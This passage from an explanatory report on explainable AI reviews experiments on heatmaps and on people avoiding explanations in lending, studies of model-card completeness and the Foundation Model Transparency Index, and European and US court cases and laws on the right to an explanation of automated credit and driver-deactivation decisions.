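The heatmap most likely helped because it made the AI's output easy to check. A worker could compare the highlighted part of the board with a picture of a faultless board and see whether a component was missing. In the maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues, explanations also helped when they made checking easy.

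The comparison also gave heatmaps an advantage, because people without them had only a single number for the whole image, while the heatmap showed people where to look, as the circles did for the lung radiologists. The benefit may therefore have come from the location rather than from any insight into the AI's reasoning. Adding a third group that saw a plain circle around the suspicious area would have tested this.

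The AI was also very accurate. The reported results imply that it was right about 195 of the 200 circuit boards and 45 of the 50 X-rays, so there was much to gain from persuading people to follow it. Radiologists with heatmaps accepted more of the correct advice but overruled less of the wrong advice, which partly fits the pattern of a persuasive explanation. The workers with heatmaps did better on both, but the evidence that they overruled more wrong advice comes from only five images.

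Expertise probably explains little of the difference. When Senoner and colleagues repeated the factory task with online workers who had no relevant experience, heatmaps raised balanced accuracy by 6.3 percentage points, almost as much as the 7.7 points for the factory workers.

Hospital clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' study gained only 1.5 points when heatmaps were added to an ordinary model's predictions. Senoner and colleagues suggest that the clinicians trusted the AI less because they also saw a deliberately biased model. The task may also help explain the small gain, because highlighting a patch of lung doesn't show whether the cause is pneumonia or heart failure.

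### Whether people want explanations

People do not always look at the explanations available to them, although companies often assume they will. Chan (2026), in *Preference for Explainable AI*, tested this with people who acted as loan officers for a private American lender. They had to allocate a real $10,000 loan between two unemployed borrowers, one rated low risk by an AI and the other high risk. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute*, about 80 percent chose to see the AI's ratings, but only about 45 percent chose to see an explanation when offered one.

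Some participants received a fixed bonus of $0.50, and others received $1 if the loan was repaid. Altiorem's *Preference for explainable AI*, a summary of the paper, reports that participants whose bonus depended on repayment were more likely to look at the ratings, but also 8.8 percentage points more likely to avoid the explanation. This gap almost disappeared when arbitrary details replaced the borrowers' race and gender. Some participants evidently avoided the explanation because they preferred not to learn that the profitable choice was discriminatory, rather than because they disliked explanations in general.

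Their reluctance makes sense because the explanation could cost them money. Participants who learned that race and gender had raised a borrower's risk rating were 7.4 points more likely to move towards an equal split of the loan. Avoiding the explanation let them follow the AI with a clearer conscience. But when participants could penalise others who had accepted biased recommendations, they imposed 51 percent higher penalties on those who had chosen not to see the explanation.

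A second experiment found that people can also undervalue explanations when there is no moral conflict. An AI rated a loan as high risk, possibly because the borrower had been out of work for two years. Participants said how much they would pay to learn whether this gap had caused the rating. They then learned that the borrower had spent those years studying full time for a professional certificate.

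This made the explanation more useful, because participants now had good reason to discount the rating if the gap had caused it, but the rating might still be sound if something else had. Yet the amount they would pay for the explanation fell by 25.6 percent. It rose by 23.7 percent only after someone took them through the reasoning. A loan officer who knows that a debt is a bridging loan may likewise not realize that this gives her more reason to ask what drove the AI's recommendation.

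Because Chan assigned the bonuses at random, the experiment is good evidence that incentives can cause people to avoid explanations. But Chan recruited the participants online, as the AEA RCT Registry's *Preference for Explainable AI Experiment* records, and a dollar is a small stake. Real loan officers have more money at stake but also face supervisors and audits. The experiment gives a bank that pays its officers by results a reason to show explanations of possible bias automatically, or to send them to an auditor, instead of leaving officers to ask for them.

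Loan applicants may want different explanations depending on the outcome. In *Understanding Consumer Preferences for Explanations Generated by XAI Algorithms* (2021), people preferred a ranking of important features to a counterfactual when the lender approved the loan, but had no clear preference when it refused. The second result is a little surprising, since a counterfactual is most useful to someone who wants to reverse a refusal.

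### How complete model descriptions are

Most public model cards are on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. *What's documented in AI?* (2024) analysed 32,000 of them and found that frequently downloaded models had longer cards. The cards contain much more about how developers built a model than about its risks. In a sample of 100, *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) found the model's architecture and test metrics in over 90 percent, unsuitable uses in roughly 60 percent and anything on interpretability in about 20 percent.

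*A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face* (2026) used software to extract standard facts about roughly 98,000 models. It found training datasets for 39 percent, technical limitations for 17 percent and a safety risk assessment for 10 percent. It found intended uses for none, which can't be right if many model cards list unsuitable uses. The software probably missed information that developers had written in prose, so the other figures may also be too low.

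*Model Hubs and Beyond* (2025) inspected the model cards of 500 models and found only a weak link between a card's completeness and the model's performance. So a bank choosing between two models would still have to test both on its own applicants.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores the largest developers, awarding one point for each of 100 kinds of information a company discloses. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that the average score fell sharply after rising the year before.

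| Edition | Companies | Average score | Highest score | Where the information came from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 | Public sources |
| 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | Reports by the companies |
| 2025 | 13 | 40.7 | 95 | Reports by seven companies, researchers' own searches for six |

IBM scored 95 in 2025, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 36. Releasing a model's weights did not guarantee that a company was open about how it made the model. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba all release weights, but they averaged only 30.

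The trend is less clear than it looks from the averages. Part of the rise in 2024 came from inviting companies to publish new information in their reports. In 2025 the researchers changed many of the criteria and added companies that had never taken part, including DeepSeek and xAI. But adding companies doesn't account for the drops in individual scores, such as Meta's 29 points, Mistral's 37 and OpenAI's 14. Some disclosures also disappeared. AI21 Labs published the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025.

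Companies disclosed the least about their training data, their computing power, and how people use their models and what effects this has. They published many test results, but none adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the test questions. Without this information, readers can't tell whether a high test score reflects ability or memorised answers. The index measures only disclosure, so a company that thoroughly documents an unsafe model could still score well on it.

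### Measuring the harm avoided

Few studies measure whether explanations or model descriptions prevent harm. Reinhard, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Explanations in Human-AI Interaction*, reviewed 107 experiments and concluded that it remains unclear how explanations affect people's perceptions and, through them, real-world outcomes. They also called for more research on long-term effects.

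The factory experiment comes closest, because a missed defect has obvious consequences. Workers with heatmaps missed about two of the 28 defective boards, compared with five for workers without. But 14 percent of the boards were defective, a higher share than inspectors normally see. At that rate, workers with heatmaps would catch one more defect in every 65 boards. If only one board in 200 were defective and workers detected the same share of defects, they would have to inspect about 1,800 boards to catch one more, and people may become less attentive when defects are so rare.

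In lending, the harm would be harder to count. A bank could give explanations to randomly chosen branches and compare how many faulty refusals each branch corrected, but it would need an independent review to find the ones nobody noticed.

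## What laws, courts and regulators have required

Some people who notice that an automated decision has harmed them ask for an explanation, and go to court when they don't get a useful one. Their cases are not representative, because people rarely sue when they get a good explanation. But the cases involve real decisions and years of dispute, so they show what organisations disclose when asked and how hard it is to get more.

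### The refused phone contract

An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer known in the court papers as CK. The operator relied on an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which had found that she was not creditworthy enough.

CK invoked the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. Article 22 restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. Where such decisions are lawful, the person affected can usually contest the outcome, give their own view and demand that a human step in. Article 15 lets them ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved".

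The agency sent CK a score and told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". The score suggested very good credit standing, the opposite of the assessment that had lost her the contract. In October 2019, an Austrian court held that the agency had not explained enough, and the decision became final. The agency supplied nothing further. The City of Vienna, which had to enforce the decision, nevertheless concluded that the agency had met its obligation, so CK went to court again.

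This time the court in Vienna had to specify what the agency owed her, and it appointed an expert to help. The expert's minimum list had four items:

- the personal data that went into the score
- the mathematical formula
- the value the agency gave CK on each factor
- the intervals within which different data receive the same value

The expert also wanted the agency to disclose the scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check the answer. The court in Vienna asked the EU's highest court how much of this the GDPR requires.

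#### What the agency had to explain

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that Article 15 of the GDPR gives people "a genuine right to an explanation". The right covers both how the automated procedure works (a global explanation) and how it produced the person's own result (a local explanation). The court reasoned that people cannot effectively contest a decision if they don't understand the reasons for it.

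The agency must therefore describe the procedure and principles it actually applied. CK must be able to understand which of her data it used and, according to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), how it used them. The agency must explain this even if the calculation is complex.

The court held that an agency does not satisfy the duty by handing over its algorithm, whether as a complex formula or as a detailed account of every step, because neither is concise and intelligible. A person given all the parameters of a neural network would have the complete model but still not know why she was refused. The court suggested that the agency could instead tell CK how much a change in her data would have changed the result. The Swiss banking law site CDBF, in *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm*, calls this a good method and links it to counterfactual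 explanations.

The hypothetical lender could follow the court's suggestion by telling the applicant with good income and high debt, "with low debt you would have scored 70." Giving her the Shapley value for debt would not fit the suggestion, because Shapley values don't measure the effect of a change. The lender's four-row score table might also be acceptable, since the court objected to complex formulas, not simple rules.

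The words "actually applied" amount to a legal requirement that explanations be faithful. An agency that described a simple surrogate fitted to its model could break the rule wherever the two differ. However, the court did not discuss particular methods or adopt the expert's list. The federation of German consumer organisations, vzbv, notes that the judgment does not specify what information an explanation must contain.

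#### How courts weigh trade secrets

Dun & Bradstreet argued that trade secrecy protected it from having to disclose more, and Austrian law generally denied people access to information that would compromise a trade secret. The court held that the GDPR does not allow such a blanket exclusion. An agency that claims secrecy must show the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in each case and decides how much the person may see. The same applies to other people's data, such as the scores on the expert's list.

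So a judge may be able to verify an explanation that CK cannot. This is a sensible compromise, but it requires judges or regulators with the time and skill to check explanations, and the court in Vienna needed an expert even to tell it what the agency should disclose.

Few people would pursue a dispute over a phone contract for as long as CK did. When the Court of Justice ruled in February 2025, she still had no adequate explanation, more than five years after winning her final decision. The Court interprets EU law and leaves the dispute itself to the national court.

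### When a score counts as a decision

CK could ask the credit agency for an explanation even though it was the phone operator that had refused her. The Court of Justice had settled this in *SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)* (2023), a German case. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from the credit agency SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to delete entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its business partners made the decisions.

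If that argument had succeeded, nobody would have had to explain the score. SCHUFA would not have had to because it would not have counted as making a decision, and the lender could not have done so because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The court prevented this by treating the score itself as an automated decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that banks refused a loan in almost all cases when the score was low.

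The woman had complained to the data protection authority in October 2018. PPC Land reports in *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers* that the administrative court in Wiesbaden ruled in late 2025 that SCHUFA had not adequately explained her score of 85.96 percent. According to a summary by IHK Saarland, a regional chamber of commerce, the court held that abstract or general information was not enough and that SCHUFA had to set out the procedure it had applied in her case. The court ordered the authority to intervene but let the authority choose how.

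In *Endurteil v. 29.04.2025* (2025), another German court, LG Bayreuth, required an intelligible account of which inputs affect a score, how they affect it and how much weight each carries. It also accepted that people may claim damages for the feeling of powerlessness that opaque scoring can cause.

In June 2026, Austria's highest administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), interpreted the right to an explanation more narrowly. A mail-order company had looked up a man's credit score. A lower court ordered the credit agency to explain the score, because a poor one could lead the company's system to automatically refuse payment by invoice or instalments. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof overturned that ruling because the lower court had not established that anyone had actually made a decision about the man based on the score, and the possibility of one was not enough.

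This follows from the wording of the GDPR, but it can make the right to information hard to use. A customer who is not offered the option to pay by invoice may not know that a score is the reason, and she may need information from the company before she can show that she has a right to information from the agency.

On the same day, the court held that the general economic statistics behind a score are not personal data, so people cannot obtain them through the ordinary right to see their own data. *Statistical credit score inputs fall outside GDPR, Austrian court rules* (PPC Land, 2026) points out that the ruling did not settle whether an agency must disclose these statistics when it explains an automated decision.

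In March 2026, SCHUFA announced a score that makes many such requests unnecessary. According to Fiedler (2026), in *Neuer SCHUFA-Score*, it uses twelve factors with published weights, and people can calculate the result themselves. It is the kind of interpretable model Rudin recommends. The timing suggests that the litigation influenced the decision, but SCHUFA may also have had commercial reasons.

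### Uber's automatic deactivations

In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824.99 million for letting software deactivate drivers' accounts. The case began in France, where an association complained on behalf of more than 170 drivers. According to *Automated decisions* (2026), by the French regulator CNIL, accounts were deactivated temporarily for suspected fraud, and temporarily or permanently for low customer ratings. The Dutch authority found that no human took part in these decisions, which stopped drivers from earning through Uber.

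It also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about the automated decisions. PPC Land, in *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026), takes the decision to mean that a notice of deactivation does not count as meaningful information about the logic behind the deactivation. A driver who learns only that his account is blocked cannot tell whether to dispute a customer's rating or an accusation that he took a detour to raise the fare.

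Uber has appealed. It denies ever automating permanent deactivations and says that temporary suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, as Sterling reports in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. Uber also calls the fine disproportionate because it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe over low ratings in 2021. The authority fined Uber for conduct from 2018 to 2022, which it says Uber has since stopped.

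The fine is weaker evidence about explanations than its size suggests, because the main violation was the lack of human involvement, which no explanation would have cured. The published summary also does not divide the sum between the two findings. The same complaint had already led to a €10 million fine in 2023 for transparency failures alone. One of those failures was that Uber gave drivers its guidance notes only in English (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, *Besluit tot oplegging van een bestuurlijke boete aan Uber*, 2023).

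Drivers had also sued Uber themselves. In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal rejected Uber's claim that humans reviewed the decisions, finding the reviews only symbolic, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023). The court also refused to let Uber cite trade secrets to withhold information needed to explain its algorithmic decisions.

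### Duties to explain a decision

The GDPR's right normally covers only decisions made without meaningful human involvement, and people can use it only if they know about it. PPC Land's *Most Dutch people do not know their rights when algorithms decide* (2026) reports that nearly two in five people in a Dutch survey did not know they could ask for human intervention.

The EU's new consumer credit directive, which has applied since 20 November 2026, fills part of the first gap. It covers any assessment of creditworthiness that involves automated processing of personal data, even if a loan officer makes the final decision. The applicant can ask the lender for a clear explanation of the assessment, including its logic, its risks and its effect on the decision. She can also give her view and ask for a review. A lender that refuses her must tell her that it used automated processing and how she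 can contest the result, so she is more likely to know about these rights.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives a similar right over decisions based on high-risk AI systems, which include most credit scoring and many systems for hiring and public benefits. Anyone seriously affected by such a decision can ask the organisation using the system (the deployer) what role the AI played and what the main elements of the decision were. The right applies even when a human is involved in the decision, but only where other EU law doesn't already provide it. CDBF expects the *Dun & Bradstreet* judgment to help courts interpret Article 86. The EU has postponed the main rules for these systems to December 2027.

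American law has required lenders to explain refusals of credit for longer. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses an application must either state its specific reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. It may not simply say that she failed to reach the required score or did not meet its internal standards. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau stated in 2022 that using a complex algorithm does not excuse a lender from giving specific reasons. That guidance only interprets the law, so the duty would apply without it.

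An American notice can be much less detailed than the explanation CK was entitled to. According to the official commentary on Regulation B, a lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant. For the hypothetical lender, "high debt" could be enough, and it would not have to add that the applicant would have scored 70 without that factor. But the applicant receives the reason, or at least an offer of it, without first having to find out about a right in data protection law.

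The Dutch data protection authority has tried to make the GDPR's requirements more concrete. Its draft guidance of April 2026 would require two forms of explanation, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Data Protection Authority closes consultation on guidance addressing the right to explanation* (2026), and discusses the boundary between general and specific ones. It also covers when organisations should explain a decision and how they should present the explanation (Hogan Lovells, *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM*, 2026).

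The underlying law may soon change. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed turning Article 22 from an individual right into a list of conditions under which organisations may automate decisions. Britain has already relaxed its version. Organisations there can now rely on their own legitimate interests to automate decisions if they inform people and let them contest the result, according to Mills & Reeve's *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (2026).

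### Duties to describe a system in advance

Under Article 13 of the GDPR, an organisation that collects someone's data for automated decisions must tell them so before it makes a decision, and must give them meaningful information about the logic and the likely consequences. The Court of Justice treats this duty and the right to ask for information under Article 15 as parts of one whole. A lender might tell people that its system weighs income and debt and that a low score leads to refusal, so an applicant could correct an outdated debt record before applying.

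The AI Act's up-front duties are mostly owed by one company to another. The provider of a high-risk system must give deployers instructions that set out its purpose, accuracy and known limits, and where appropriate its performance for particular groups of people. These instructions resemble a model card, but the law requires them. A bank could learn from them that a scoring model works badly for applicants under 25, but the applicants have no general right to see them. The bank only has to tell applicants that it is using a high-risk system.

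California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large developers of the most capable models to publish a safety framework describing how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone build weapons. Outsiders can then compare what a company does with what it promised, which is useful for safety. The framework does not explain why a model gives a particular output, so it does not help someone who wants to know why they were refused a loan.

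| Law | Who gets the information | When | What it covers | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15 | Decision subject | On request | Procedure and principles actually applied to her data | 2018 |
| Consumer credit directive | Loan applicant | On request | Logic, risks and effect of the credit assessment | November 2026 |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Decision subject | On request | Role of the AI and main elements of the decision | Depends on the high-risk rules, postponed to December 2027 |
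| Regulation B (US) | Refused applicant | With the refusal or on request | Specific main reasons | Long in force |
| GDPR, Article 13 | Person supplying data | In advance | Logic and likely consequences of automated decisions | 2018 |
| AI Act, instructions for use | Deployer | In advance | Purpose, accuracy and limits of the system | December 2027 |
| SB 53 (California) | The public | In advance | Developer's handling of catastrophic risks | January 2026 |
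| RAISE Act (New York) | The public | In advance | Developer's handling of catastrophic risks | January 2027 |

### Whether explanations help people contest decisions

The Court of Justice bases the right to an explanation on the right to contest a decision. Fresz and colleagues, and Górski, criticised this connection in 2026, arguing that a technically correct explanation may not help anyone contest a decision. The earlier proofs by Freiesleben and colleagues support this criticism, since an odd-looking counterfactual shows only that the model errs somewhere near the applicant's case.

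How much an explanation helps depends on what is wrong with the decision. Suppose the hypothetical lender refuses three people and truthfully tells each that the reason was high debt. The first has no such debt, because the lender has confused her with someone else, and she now knows which record to challenge. The second person's debt is a bridging loan that he will repay next month, and the explanation prompts him to say so. The third has lasting debts but has always kept up the repayments. The explanation gives her no grounds for a challenge, because it accurately describes a rule she thinks is too crude. To challenge the rule, she would need evidence of how often people like her default, which only the lender has.

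Even the person with the false record might not have needed an explanation to find the mistake. The Court of Justice noted that the right to check one's data is separate from the right to learn the logic behind a decision, so she could have asked for her file and looked there. With an explanation, she would not have to search every entry for the one that affected the decision.

People are clearly worse off with no information. In a warning about online tests for job applicants, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens says that some employers see more detailed results than the candidates do, which makes it difficult or impossible for candidates to defend themselves. This supports the court's view that people need to understand a decision to contest it, but it does not show that understanding is enough.

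Another defence of the right is that it mainly forces organisations to keep an account of what their systems do. On this view, it can be worthwhile even if few people ask and fewer win. A credit agency that may have to explain any score to a judge needs to know how it produced each one, and has a reason not to use factors it would be embarrassed to name. CK's case fits this argument well, because her request exposed the contradiction between the score she received and the assessment the phone operator acted on, and the court held that the agency would have to explain the difference. SCHUFA's published weights also suggest that pressure to explain can change the model.

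The cases support this defence better than they support the claim that explanations help individuals. None of the rulings describes someone using an explanation to overturn a refusal. But people brought these cases because they had not received an adequate explanation, so the rulings can't show how useful one would have been. They also can't show how many organisations improved their records to avoid a lawsuit. An explanation protects people only if somebody competent examines it. In Vienna, the enforcing authority had accepted one that contradicted the facts.

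An applicant who finds a good argument still needs a reviewer who can act on it. The Dutch authority argued in its March 2025 draft guidance on human intervention that reviewers must have real authority to overrule an algorithm and must use it when there is reason to. If the lender's reviewer can only confirm the score, the man with the bridging loan will still be refused, even if he gets a full explanation.
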